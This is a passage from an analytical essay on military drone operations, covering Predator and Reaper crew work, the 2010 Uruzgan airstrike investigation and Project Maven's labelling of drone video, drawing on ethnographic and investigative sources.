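Lindsay still emphasises organisations when he writes about AI. In an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), he argues that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does. He also does not think that digital records necessarily hide mistakes. In *Target Practice* he suggests that drone strikes may allow better oversight than raids like those in Anbar, because the people who carry out the strikes work far apart and have to share records that lawyers and senior officials can also inspect.

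## The daily work of Predator and Reaper crews

Lindsay's hope that drone strikes might allow better oversight than raids depends on how far apart drone crews work. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are armed, uncrewed propeller aircraft about the size of a small private plane. The US Air Force flies them through "remote split" operations, in which one crew launches the aircraft near the war and another flies it from the United States.

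*24/7*, Elish's (2018) dissertation on drone operations, describes how two crews share a flight. At a base within reach of the fighting, a launch and recovery crew takes the aircraft up by a direct radio link and checks its systems. They then hand it over, by telephone or in a chat room, to a pilot in a ground control station in a place like Nevada or New York. Commands and pictures then travel between the station and the aircraft through undersea cables, an American base in Europe (usually Ramstein in Germany) and a commercial satellite. Because this route adds a delay of about three seconds and the satellite link sometimes drops out, the launch crew takes control again for the landing.

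The Air Force first worked this way in September 2001, when three of its pilots, in civilian clothes, flew a Predator from a trailer at CIA headquarters to look for Osama bin Laden. The Predator had been in use since 1995. Britain adopted remote split only around 2012 and Canada did not use it, so Elish objects to histories that present it as the inevitable next step in warfare.

According to a 2014 count that Elish cites, round-the-clock operations take four aircraft and 210 people, 61 of them near the war and 149 in the United States. Only 28 are pilots or sensor operators, and twice as many are intelligence analysts. Sensor operators control the cameras and the targeting laser.

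### One shift

The pilot and sensor operator sit side by side in a dark, cold trailer, facing at least six screens of maps, video, flight data and chat windows. A former fighter pilot told Elish that getting into an F-22 felt "like putting on a second skin", but the drone's control station felt like the "worst designed system in history". Another pilot thought it looked as if someone had just kept adding screens.

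The third member of the crew, the mission coordinator, handles much of the communication with everyone else. For *A "Thin-Slicing" Approach to Understanding Cognitive Challenges in Complex Command and Control*, Drury and Darling (2007) spent three days interviewing and watching coordinators at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Both worked for MITRE, a research organisation that advises the American government. Coordinators had once sat in the control stations, but by then they worked together in a separate building, at ten desks arranged in a horseshoe. Each faced three computer displays, with the drone's video projected on the wall above.

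A coordinator first sits down with the person going off shift, who explains what the aircraft is doing and describes the people in the chat rooms. The description helps because these people appear under their roles, not their names, and change with every shift. The coordinator also learns what the "customer" (the unit the drone is supporting) wants the crew to do, such as search a road and then follow a car.

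When the crew is following a car, the coordinator describes its colour and type so that everyone watches the same one. Anyone who looks away from the video says "head down", and somebody else keeps watching. If they lose the car in traffic, the coordinator rewinds a recording to find it. An experienced coordinator also tries to guess where the car is going, which may be a mosque if it is near prayer time. The coordinator often has to guess because the customer may not explain why the car matters. Some coordinators search for background themselves, and another way to cope with the lack of explanation is to keep the same person on a mission for a week.

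Analysts at other bases, such as Hurlburt Field in Florida, screen the same video. The coordinator's priority is to answer the customer's chat messages, even if that means missing some of the video, because other people are watching it and the recording can be checked later.

The pilot talks directly to a joint terminal attack controller, who travels with the troops and directs air strikes. The coordinator can hear the pilot talking to the sensor operator but not to the controller. When the coordinator hears nothing, the crew may have nothing to do, or the pilot may be entering data or talking to the controller. Coordinators can't tell which, so they sometimes interrupt at the wrong moment.

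If the customer asks for a missile strike, the coordinator checks that the situation meets the rules of engagement while the crew moves the aircraft into position and asks the controller for permission to fire. Military lawyers may assess the likely harm to civilians. Afterwards, the drone stays overhead and the crew inspects the damage. Most shifts include no strike. *Driving drones can be a drag* (Chu, 2012) describes shifts of up to twelve hours spent mainly watching and waiting.

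Junior coordinators are sometimes reluctant to tell a superior to do something differently. At Nellis, crews dealt with this by addressing each other as "pilot", "sensor" and "MC" instead of by rank. *Using Ethnography for Understanding Team Decision-Making in a Time-Sensitive Military Setting* (Drury 2005) had already described how rank could block a warning. Drury used a method derived from Suchman's work to study an exercise with an older drone, the Pioneer, whose crew was supposed to film bombs hitting buildings beside an airstrip. In a tent thirty feet from the drone's controls, a master sergeant noticed that the video showed no ridge behind the runway, so it had to be the wrong airstrip. A staff sergeant radioed the major in charge of the drone crew, who told her they were too busy to listen. She said "yes, sir" and gave up. The lieutenant beside her walked over to tell them in person,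 which would have been impossible if the crew had been in Nevada.

Drury and Darling visited for only three days and could not establish who normally talked to whom. Each person they asked gave a slightly different answer. They weren't sure whether their questions were at fault or the work really varied that much. The people at Nellis checked the findings and corrected little apart from the description of this coordination.

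### A fighter pilot's study of Reaper crews

In his 2011 MIT doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, Cullen asks what crews know during a mission and how they come to know it. He was an Air Force fighter pilot, and he combined ethnography with a history of the aircraft. He describes how crews in several places "represent, transform, and propagate information to find and kill targets". Hutchins had described navigators in much the same way, except that they used the information to work out a ship's position. In Cullen's account, people in different places identify a target together by describing what is in the video, comparing it with what they know and passing the result on. Whether they agree depends on their experience, their trust in the automation and their dealings with each other.

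Cullen traces how crews and machines work together to the equipment, policy assumptions, ideas about how to use the aircraft and the professional identities of the people who fly it. The awkward control station is therefore only partly a design mistake, since better screens would not change who outranks whom or what the customer chooses to explain. The workarounds at Nellis dealt with both technical and social problems. The recording made up for having too many windows to watch at once, and calling people by their jobs made up for differences in rank. Some workarounds also carried risks. For example, coordinators wrote changes to the mission plan by hand, and Drury and Darling list such updates as a source of errors.

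Elish draws on an Air Force officer's dissertation about crew training, evidently Cullen's, and describes it as redacted. Readers can't judge whether the missing passages would strengthen or complicate its conclusions. Lindsay's article on the SEALs, by contrast, went through military review without cuts.

### Elish on hidden labour

Elish had no such access during her fourteen months of fieldwork, which she did between 2010 and 2015 at six locations in the United States. For several months she discussed interviewing pilots in cooperation with the Air Force, but the plan fell through. A Pentagon directive on research with military personnel restricted her more than it did journalists, some of whom got further onto the bases. She went to industry conferences, visited laboratories, volunteered for a group that promotes the civilian drone industry, and took classes at MIT, where she met Air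 Force officers working on doctorates. She saw control stations used for training but never a live mission. To protect the people she talked to, most of whom were officers, she merged individuals into composite characters and disguised the bases.

She found that her choice of words affected how people treated her. Officers disliked the word "drone", which they associated with killer robots and a misinformed public. One commander joked that he would end the interview if she used it. The Air Force had switched to the term "remotely piloted aircraft" in 2010, apparently to acknowledge the people involved.

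Elish mainly argues that automation rearranges and hides human labour rather than eliminating it. When people talk about an "unmanned" aircraft, they lose sight of the analysts in Florida and of the mechanics overseas, who she was told were almost always contractors. The aircraft also need trained pilots, and in 2015 the Air Force had to scale back its planned number of drone flights because it had too few of them. Elish also worries about responsibility, because writers who treat the drone as the thing that acts may not ask which people acted. She takes up this concern in her reading of the inquiry into the 2010 Uruzgan airstrike and in her idea of the moral crumple zone.

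The figure of 210 people is hard to interpret on its own, because aircraft with pilots on board also need mechanics, planners and analysts. A fair test would compare the staff each method needs for the same hours of watching. The Predator is also a weak example of automation, because people flew it by remote control. Even if Elish was right about the system she studied, her argument doesn't show that automation can never reduce total work. Software that could watch video reliably might replace many of those 56 analysts, though it would also create jobs building and checking it.

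Elish's account of drone work as a job is more convincing. Officers told her it was honourable military service, but she thought it increasingly resembled civilian employment, with its concerns about pay, flexibility and security. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies military robots, had made a related argument in a 2013 article on what he called "bureaucratized killing". Elish adopts his warning against "heroic/antiheroic mythologies", in which scholars either praise or condemn drone pilots.

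Treating the work as labour also raises practical matters such as rest. From Balloons to Drones' *Flipping the Script* explains that the Air Force adopted a 24-month cycle in which units would spend at most six months in combat. Drone crews fought from their home bases, so it was unclear how the rule applied to them. The first protected sixty-day break for a drone unit began in October 2020, nineteen years after the flights from the CIA's trailer.

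### Distance and intimacy

Drone crews may be thousands of miles from someone they have watched for days, a mixture that Gusterson (2016), in *Drone*, calls "remote intimacy". This makes them an awkward case for the common view that killing gets easier with distance, which owes much to Dave Grossman's 1995 book *On Killing*. Gusterson retells a New Yorker account of the strike that killed Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Taliban in Pakistan. CIA officials watched Mehsud, on a roof with his wife, receive an intravenous drip just before the missiles killed him and eleven others.

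Gusterson, an anthropologist, points out that this closeness was one-way and only visual. He contrasts it with the account a Pakistani family gave members of Congress. A drone had killed 67-year-old Momina Bibi while her grandchildren were outside with her. The children described shaking ground, black smoke, a poisonous smell and a scream.

Watching people closely doesn't necessarily make a crew sympathise with them. In *The Territory of the Screen*, Gregory (2016) quotes a former sensor operator who "stopped seeing people on the screen as people" and saw dots or ants. Crews also used the word "bugsplat", originally a technical term from a computer simulation of blasts. But an operator whom Mindell quotes in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own* rejected the comparison with video games: "This stuff is real. I'm taking real lives." Mindell, who supervised Cullen's thesis, thinks operators'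 experience comes as much from their relationships with other people as from the machinery.

Both reactions may be common, but a few quotations can't show how common. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* observes that almost two decades after the Predator's first armed mission, only a handful of airmen had told their stories. The best evidence on how crews react comes from Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown Predators and Reapers. He interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from thirteen squadrons, all of whom had killed someone with a drone.

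Some of Campo's results count against a simple version of remote intimacy. Crews who had followed a target for a long time before killing him reacted much like those who had not, and high-definition video made no difference. Crews reacted most strongly after strikes in which friendly troops were in danger, or in which they had harmed or nearly harmed people or property they weren't aiming at. The finding about friendly troops fits Mindell's emphasis on relationships, since the crews had been working with those troops. Sensor operators reported negative reactions more often than pilots did, and people with no earlier combat deployment reported them more often than those who had deployed before. More than a fifth of those interviewed had felt both positive and negative emotions about the same event.

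None of the 111 respondents thought that flying a drone was like playing a video game. But serving crew members may have been guarded because they were answering a senior officer from their own community. About 4% of them had avoided taking a shot because they did not want to kill, and half of these had tried to hide it from their commanders.

### What wears crews down

Gusterson writes that drone operators seem to have high rates of post-traumatic stress disorder. Elish was also interested in this at first, but the officers she met hardly mentioned it and thought the press had misunderstood it. She dropped the subject, but acknowledged that the stigma of combat stress could explain their silence.

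Between 2009 and 2011, Air Force researchers surveyed more than 800 drone operators. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots had "high operational stress", as did 41% of sensor operators and 39% of intelligence coordinators. Crew members linked this stress more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. The survey neither confirms nor refutes Gusterson's impression, because high operational stress isn't a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. It does suggest that better shifts would help more crews than trauma treatment would, although crews could have both.

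Shifts may also affect how people cope after a strike. Campo found that crew members in squadrons that did not usually socialise after missions were over three times as likely to report a negative emotional response to their first strike. Socialising may help, but squadrons that socialise could also have better commanders or easier schedules.

### A laboratory experiment

The coordinators at Nellis complained that they couldn't watch all their windows at once. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a tool for this kind of problem in a simulated command centre. Their 25 participants were students, mostly cadets, with an average age of 22. Each supervised three computer-simulated drone operators who were protecting a convoy. The participants used three 70-inch screens and a touchscreen table, and an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they didn't look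 at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the software displayed a warning message, changed a colour or flashed a box.

Each participant did one trial with these cues and one without, and the researchers varied the order. Twice in each trial, they called the participant away to do something else. They scored performance out of 100, with 50 points for the convoy's condition at the end, 35 for speed and 15 for reporting late air strikes.

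Average scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among participants who had the cues in their second trial. Those who had them in their first trial did about equally well both times.

Practice probably explains this pattern, but only in part. If the cues and a first round of practice each added ten points, participants who got the cues second would gain twenty. Those who got them first would lose ten points when the cues were removed and gain ten from practice, so their score would stay the same. If the cues did nothing, this group should have improved without them. The results would also fit if the cues helped only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues recommend a further experiment with separate groups to rule out learning.

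It is unclear how the cues worked, since 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed them. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool is unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used the information unconsciously. The cues did not measurably speed up the first decision after an interruption. Two of sixteen comparisons of where and how people looked showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one. Both were for the bar displaying the convoy's condition.

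Despite these problems, the researchers could put the same people through similar missions with and without a tool, which Cullen and Elish could not do. This was possible because the researchers had written the missions, specified in their software which changes mattered, and planned decisions that each had a best answer. At Nellis, a coordinator might not know why the car on the screen was important, so nobody could have programmed a cue to point out the turn that mattered.

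Fieldwork is better at finding problems that nobody has thought to test. Drury and Darling noticed the silences on the audio channel and the effects of rank, but they couldn't say how often either led to a mistake. Engineers who couldn't visit Nellis used Drury and Darling's study to design a weather display for the coordinators, but it would take an experiment like Jei's to show whether the display improved the coordinators' work. Testing what went wrong in the Pioneer tent would be harder, because the experimenters would need a real difference in rank and a major who was too busy to listen.

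## The Uruzgan airstrike of 2010

Outside researchers rarely get to observe live drone missions, but they can read what one Predator crew said to each other for more than three hours before an attack. On 21 February 2010, two American helicopters fired on three vehicles in central Afghanistan that the Predator had been following since before dawn. The passengers were all civilians, but the ground commander who ordered the strike believed they were Taliban fighters coming to surround his men.

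Major General Timothy McHale investigated the airstrike for the Army, and his team's timeline of the night ran for 66 feet around the walls of a hangar. The Pentagon released his file of more than 2,000 pages in May 2011, after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court for it. The geographer Derek Gregory uses this file to reconstruct the night in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a three-part essay on his website, Geographical Imaginations.

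### Who was where

At about three in the morning, helicopters landed a twelve-man Special Forces team, an air controller and about fifty Afghan police and soldiers near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. They had come to look for a bomb factory, but their orders did not let them start searching until 6:15. While they waited in the dark, they heard the Taliban calling fighters to gather over the radio. Five members of the team had been wounded in an ambush on an earlier mission, and the controller was on his last mission before going home.

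Just before five, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles with flashing headlights five or six kilometres away. Their infrared sensors could not show who was inside, so they asked the crew of a nearby Predator to look. The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 5:34. After that, people in five places depended on the Predator's camera or on someone's description of what it showed.

| | Where | What they could see and hear | What they lacked |
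|---|---|---|---|
| Ground commander and air controller | Khod | Intercepted Taliban radio calls; the aircrews by radio | Any video, and the chat rooms |
| Predator crew | Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | The clearest video; the controller by radio; the screeners by chat | A view of all three vehicles while they were moving |
| Screeners (analysts who interpreted the video) | Hurlburt Field, Florida | A poorer copy of the video; chat with the crew and with Kandahar | Radio contact with the ground team |
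| Command posts | Kandahar and Bagram, Afghanistan | The video on large screens; chat; the commander's reports | A quick way to reach the commander |
| Helicopter crews | Tarin Kowt, then near Khod | The controller and other aircraft by radio | The Predator's video |

The commander had left the team's portable video receiver behind, partly because he knew that analysts would be watching on a big screen. Gregory notes that the Predator crew never learned this. They did not realise how much the commander depended on the pilot's choice of words, which the controller passed on to him.

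### How three vehicles became a convoy

The controller made up his mind about the vehicles before the Predator crew had looked at them. "Those vehicles are bad," he said when he first heard about them. Within ten minutes he thought that the rules of engagement would allow a strike on the grounds of "hostile intent" and "tactical maneuvering". The only visual information he had was that the vehicles were heading roughly towards Khod. He inferred the intent from Taliban radio calls, although nobody at Khod could tell where the speakers were. He still needed positive identification, which most of those involved wrongly took to mean finding enough weapons.

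The Predator pilot adopted the controller's language. At 5:09 he reported "definite tactical movement", and he later explained that normal civilians would have moved more randomly. The passengers were mostly Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had persecuted. Some were going to look for work in Iran, and others were going to university, to see a doctor or to visit relatives. They were travelling together because they were afraid of the Taliban, and some of the men probably stood guard at stops. The crew took these lookouts as a sign that the group was Taliban.

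When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, one of the crew said, "that's what they do." Praying is evidence of an attack only if insurgents are more likely than civilians to do it. Devout travellers of any kind might have stopped to pray at that hour, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate of the likelihood of an attack.

At about 6:50, two American fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were avoiding a fight or trying to outflank his team. In Florida, the screeners typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be flanking anyone. The pilot never passed this on. He told McHale that treating the vehicles as a threat was "the most conservative call" because it kept the troops safe. The risk was serious, since a missed attack could have killed a dozen Americans, but weighing it was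 the ground commander's job, and he couldn't do it properly without hearing the screeners' doubts. When McHale's team later asked the controller what the convoy could have done to avoid the strike, he answered, "Travelled north."

### Children, adolescents, teens

At 5:36 the screeners typed that there was at least one child near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles. Two minutes later the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the controller about "two possible children". An intelligence sergeant later read the chat messages into the record, and none contained the word "possible". The sergeant nevertheless maintained that every identification before the strike had been only a possible one.

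The matter came up again about two hours later, when the vehicles had stopped for repairs. The pilot passed on the screeners' latest count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the sensor operator estimated that they were about twelve, "more adolescents or teens", and the pilot radioed that they were in their early teens. The screeners accepted this and then reduced their count of possible children to one adolescent. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

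Gregory shows that the words also meant different things to different people. The controller had worked with Afghan allies in their teens and told McHale that a "military-age male" might be as young as thirteen. By his definition, the word "adolescent" gave him little reason to hold fire. According to village elders, the dead included boys aged three and four.

The reports of weapons became more definite, though the evidence was equally weak. When the pilot hoped he was looking at a rifle, the sensor operator suggested that it might be a warm spot where somebody had been sitting. When the crew saw no rifles, they supposed that the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles. The pilot told McHale first that they had seen long, cylindrical objects about 200 times, then that they had seen about 30 weapons, and finally that the screeners had made only one or two definite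 identifications. McHale counted three such identifications in over three and a half hours, possibly all of the same rifle. Gregory points out that rifles are so common in Afghanistan that three among so many men hardly suggested a Taliban force massing for an attack. In *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, the sociologist Alexander Holder writes that the passengers were in fact carrying none.

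### The advice that never reached Khod

Before six the commander had asked for aircraft to stand by in case of a fight. Special Forces called this kind of request an "AirTIC", from "troops in contact", the term for soldiers already exchanging fire. As the request passed from one headquarters to the next, "AirTIC" became "TIC". The helicopter crews took off believing that up to fifty Taliban with heavy weapons were closing in on the Americans.

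In Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks. He did not wake his superiors, and he wrote nothing in the log for two hours after 5:36. His replacement fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, shortly after eight. Cowan advised that there were insufficient grounds for a strike, because he saw no hostile act or intent, the vehicles were moving away and there were probably children in them. (He was less clear when McHale's team questioned him, saying that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".)

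At 8:20 Colonel Gus Benton telephoned from the higher headquarters at Bagram to press for an attack. He was convinced that the vehicles were still approaching Khod, but he had not looked at a map. One of McHale's investigators estimated that the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the village when the Americans first saw them and 15 kilometres from it when the helicopters hit them.

The officers in Kandahar decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. Nobody told the ground commander, whose team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach him, the officers would have had to type a message to the Predator crew. The crew's pilot would then have radioed the controller, who would have told the commander to turn on a satellite phone.

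By then, new radio intercepts and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages had persuaded him that an attack was imminent. He insisted that he had told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to strike. McHale's team could not check this because their transcripts of his reports from before the strike stopped at 6:50. The helicopters opened fire at 8:46, and their pilots stopped when they saw bright clothing and suspected that women were present.

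### The dead and the reprimands

The number of dead is still uncertain. Elish cites an official American statement that 16 men died and 12 people were wounded, and elders from the victims' villages who told journalists that 23 people had died. Other American figures are closer to the elders' count. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the dead at "up to 23", and the Army paid $5,000 in compensation for each of 23 deaths.

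General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. Such a reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The lead screener was a contractor, so the military could not discipline her. McHale could criticise the Predator crew but not recommend punishment, because they belonged to the Air Force. Brigadier General Robert Otto then led a separate Air Force inquiry into the crew. Holder reports that Otto accepted McHale's basic account of events but thought McHale had exaggerated the crew's part in them.

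### Bad conduct or a bad method?

McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision and ill-defined terms. He called the crew "almost juvenile in their desire to engage the targets". One of his investigators counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed set on confirming a target, and 13 in which they changed the screeners' assessments to fit that aim.

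The crew's commanding officer replied that this talk had stayed on the intercom and had not affected what the pilot told the controller. But both "possible children" and "early teens" went out over the radio, which counts against his claim. His statement that the controller had been leaning towards a strike before the crew arrived is better supported. Gregory thinks both sides had a point. In his view, the crew took up an interpretation that others had already started and strengthened it.

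McHale's criticism of terminology extended beyond this crew. The people he interviewed gave different definitions of "positive identification" or said they did not know exactly what it meant. He recommended that the armed forces stop using "military-age male" because it implied that every man was a fighter, and McChrystal agreed.

Elish objects that McHale blamed people for carrying out the procedure badly without asking whether the procedure could work. On her reading, people across the network produced positive identification by interpreting the video for one another. She borrows the idea of "professional vision" from the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin, who studied the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King. Expert witnesses at the trial taught the jury to see King, who was on the ground, as a threat. Similarly, the Predator crew had learned in training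 what to pick out and what to call it. The officers McHale interviewed spoke of a "common operating picture", and Elish points out that somebody has to make such a picture.

Her account fits the passage about the children well. Several people helped to settle on the word "teenager" in place of "child", a change that nobody saw in the video itself. However, crews must also reach correct identifications by interpreting and negotiating, so those processes alone can't explain the mistake. The screeners belonged to the same network and interpreted the same video, yet they were mostly closer to the truth.

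### Who already looked like a threat

Gregory offers a reason why the interpretations leaned one way. In earlier work he had described a militarised "scopic regime", in which what a drone crew sees depends on the armed force they belong to as well as on the camera. In the second part of his essay he notes that the crew spent far longer on the make of the vehicles than on who was in them, arguing for hours over whether one was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford. He thinks the cars were easier for them to see and more familiar to them than Afghans were. The pilot's appeal to how "normal civilians" move also put the burden of proof on people who did not know anyone was watching them.

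Elish counts Lauren Wilcox, a scholar of gender and security, among those who argue that target identification makes sense only in the context of racial and gendered distinctions and colonial history. The transcript supports the point about gender. Women and small children would have counted as civilians on sight, but a man was considered a "military-age male" until something cleared him, and nothing did. When the screeners reported that a child had helped the men load a vehicle, the pilot took this as a sign of the child's guilt.

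The crew's remarks about prayer and "man dresses" are plain evidence of prejudice, but prejudice does not explain everything. The screeners and the lawyer were also Americans looking at Afghans on a screen, and they saw children and a convoy driving away. The Afghan soldiers at Khod thought the vehicles were bringing Taliban reinforcements, because in their experience nobody else drove down from there at night with their lights on. What people did that night seems to have depended at least as much on their jobs and on whom they were afraid for.

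### What the talk did, and what the transcript leaves out

Ethnomethodologists study the practical methods people use to make sense of a situation together. The tradition began with Harold Garfinkel, whose students took random answers as good advice. Holder uses this approach to show that once the crew had categorized the vehicles as a "convoy" that was "flanking", they could interpret everything the passengers did as the action of a military force. When they saw a scuffle, for example, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields".

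Elish describes a similar study by Mair and colleagues of two American pilots who attacked British vehicles in Iraq in 2003 after mistaking them for Iraqis carrying rocket launchers. The pilots used clipped professional language to make sure that they agreed, and this helped them agree on the mistaken identification. Ethnomethodologists can show in detail how pilots reach such agreement, while a theory that explains an airstrike directly by colonial history leaves this out.

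Holder's main complaint is that other writers who use the transcript treat one crew's talk as a sample of the whole American drone programme. Shortly before the strike, the sensor operator told the mission coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" In his book *Kill Chain*, the journalist Andrew Cockburn presents this as a reminder to focus on the business at hand, which a reader would naturally take to mean the killing. But another pilot, who had joined the crew as safety observer, told McHale's team that crews typed the word in the chat room to stop people posting anything irrelevant. The sensor operator was teasing a younger colleague about remembering to do it.

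Holder admits that this example is fairly innocuous, and correcting it does not change why the passengers died. But it shows how easily readers can go wrong if they rely on the transcript alone. The Air Force made the transcript by combining the crew's intercom with their radio traffic, so it contains everything the crew said aloud but only what the controller said to aircraft. The ground commander does not speak in it at all. The transcript includes the crew's swearing, whereas most of what is known about the officers in Kandahar and Bagram comes from interviews they gave after learning that civilians had died. Because readers can follow the conversation only in the crew's room, they can easily conclude that the crew behaved worst.

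Gregory agrees that nobody can understand the strike from the transcript alone, and he lists what is missing even from the full file. The Pentagon withheld at least 400 pages, and the file contains no interview with either of the two sensor operators who worked that night. The Pentagon also has not released the chat logs or the Predator's video, so outsiders can't judge for themselves how old the figures near the vehicles looked.

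### Whether better video would have helped

The video was poor. On infrared, people appeared as pale or dark shapes, and the picture got worse as it passed through the networks. When the sensor operator zoomed in on the leading pickup, he lost sight of most of the other vehicles. The pickup carried only men, and the women and children were in the other two vehicles.

Gregory argues that even perfect pictures on every screen would not have made the scene transparent, because people would still have interpreted them differently. That is surely true of the passengers' intentions, but sharper pictures might have been enough to save their lives. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they noticed bright clothing. One of the women recalled that men and women had got out to pray at dawn, two and a half hours earlier, and a better camera might have shown them. But the screeners saw children even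 on the poor video, and their reports did not prevent the strike.

Annoyance at a report of children would not have affected the output of software that recognises people and objects, which the Pentagon began applying to drone video in 2017. The same label could also have appeared on every screen without the pilot's "possible". But the software would have been used to detect rifles too, and if it had examined 200 other long objects and mistaken only one in twenty for a rifle, it would have produced ten false reports. Somebody would also have had to decide whether to include "military-age male" as a label and at what age it began.

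A much simpler display might have helped more. Benton still thought the vehicles were closing in on Khod when their distance from it had nearly tripled, even though a symbol on the video showed their heading. Estimates of their travel time to the village ranged from the ground commander's fifteen minutes to a helicopter pilot's three hours. A program could have calculated one figure from the road and the vehicles' speed and shown it to everyone watching the video. The commander had no screen, so somebody would still have had to read it to him over the radio.

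## Project Maven and the labelling of drone video, from 2017

The screeners who followed the vehicles in Uruzgan had one Predator's video to interpret. The armed forces kept buying drones, and video accumulated faster than analysts could watch it. In 2013 Letitia Long, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, admitted that analysing so much data could be "overwhelming". In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to use software for some of the watching.

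Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general, directed Maven, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it day to day. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. Interviewed in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), she describes him as an intelligence officer infuriated by the state of military records in Iraq and Afghanistan. He could not get regular information about homemade bombs, the main cause of American deaths there. Lindsay had met similar problems in Anbar and concluded that more technology could make them worse. Cukor wanted AI, and he wanted its results to go straight to the people running operations instead of through the intelligence staff.

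### From labelled images to alerts

Maven's software was trained on archived drone video that people had labelled by hand, drawing a box around each object of interest and choosing a category for it. The first training set had about 150,000 labelled images in 38 categories, according to Suchman. Much of the footage showed nothing happening, so someone first had to clean it up and find what Shanahan called "the juicy parts where there's activity".

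To train a model of this kind, engineers give it the images, compare its boxes and categories with the ones people chose, and adjust it to reduce the difference. They then test it on labelled images they did not use in training. On new video, the model draws boxes and gives each a category and a score. Someone has to decide how high the score must be before an analyst sees an alert. If this threshold is lower, the model misses fewer vehicles but marks more rocks and sheds as vehicles. Maven also attached map coordinates to the boxes.

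Manson reports that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. A single accuracy figure does not show which mistakes a model makes. Overlooking a child and mistaking a shovel for a rifle both lower the score, but they would mislead an analyst in different ways.

### The visible part of a label

Suchman asks what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of Maven in 2017. The Pentagon disclosed that there were 38 categories but did not list them, so this may not have been one of them. A camera can show that a vehicle is a pickup truck because its cab and open bed are visible. If two labellers disagree, they can look more closely and find out who is right.

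The label "ISIS" is a claim about who is driving the truck or whom they work for. A mounted gun may be evidence for it, but other armed groups in Iraq and Syria mounted guns on pickups too, and ISIS members drove ordinary ones as well. A labeller might know from an intelligence report that a particular truck had left an ISIS base. The model gets only the picture, so it can learn only the visible features that happened to go with the label in the training footage.

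Suppose a district has 1,000 pickups, and ISIS members drive 20 of them. Half of the ISIS trucks carry a mounted gun, as do 1% of the others. Software that detected every gun without error would flag ten ISIS trucks and about ten other trucks, and a sharper camera would not change these numbers.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. If the people who label the test images assume that any armed pickup belongs to ISIS, a model that has learned the same assumption will get a perfect score. Suchman recalls a distinction that Parnas and Smith drew in the 1980s when criticising the missile shield. Engineers can verify that a system meets its specification without knowing whether the specification suits the conditions in which people will use it.

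In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who was then chairing a Pentagon advisory board, said that machine learning needed millions of examples and that terrorism, unlike traffic, was too rare to supply them. Models now need far fewer examples of a new object, but someone still has to know which trucks in the examples belonged to ISIS.

One proposed solution was to identify enemies by their behaviour. Long quoted an executive at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman who said that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Suchman objects that this approach reduces activity to movement, which software can measure from above, and makes any departure from a supposedly normal pattern suspicious. The Predator crew over Uruzgan had reasoned this way without help from software. The vehicles did stop at dawn and turn west, but the crew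 misjudged why.

### The protest at Google

Google began working on Maven in late 2017 through a staffing company in Virginia. Its involvement was little known until March 2018, when the press reported an argument about it on an internal mailing list. A Google spokesperson said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Manson disputes this in an interview that TechYes reposted. She found that many military operators hoped to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians, but very soon intended to use AI to select targets. Finding something is the first of the six steps in the American targeting process, so software can contribute to an attack without choosing whom to kill.

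On 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The project continued without Google. Suchman had joined other academics in writing to support the protesters, so she was already a public opponent of Maven when she published her analysis of it.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* is based on Suchman's distinction between hitting the designated point and designating the right target, which the Belgrade bombing illustrated. She argues that officials use the accuracy of their weapons to suggest that they have also chosen their targets well. Her example is John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who said in 2012 that drones could strike a military objective precisely while limiting other damage. He said one could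 therefore argue that no weapon had ever been better at distinguishing terrorists from innocent civilians.

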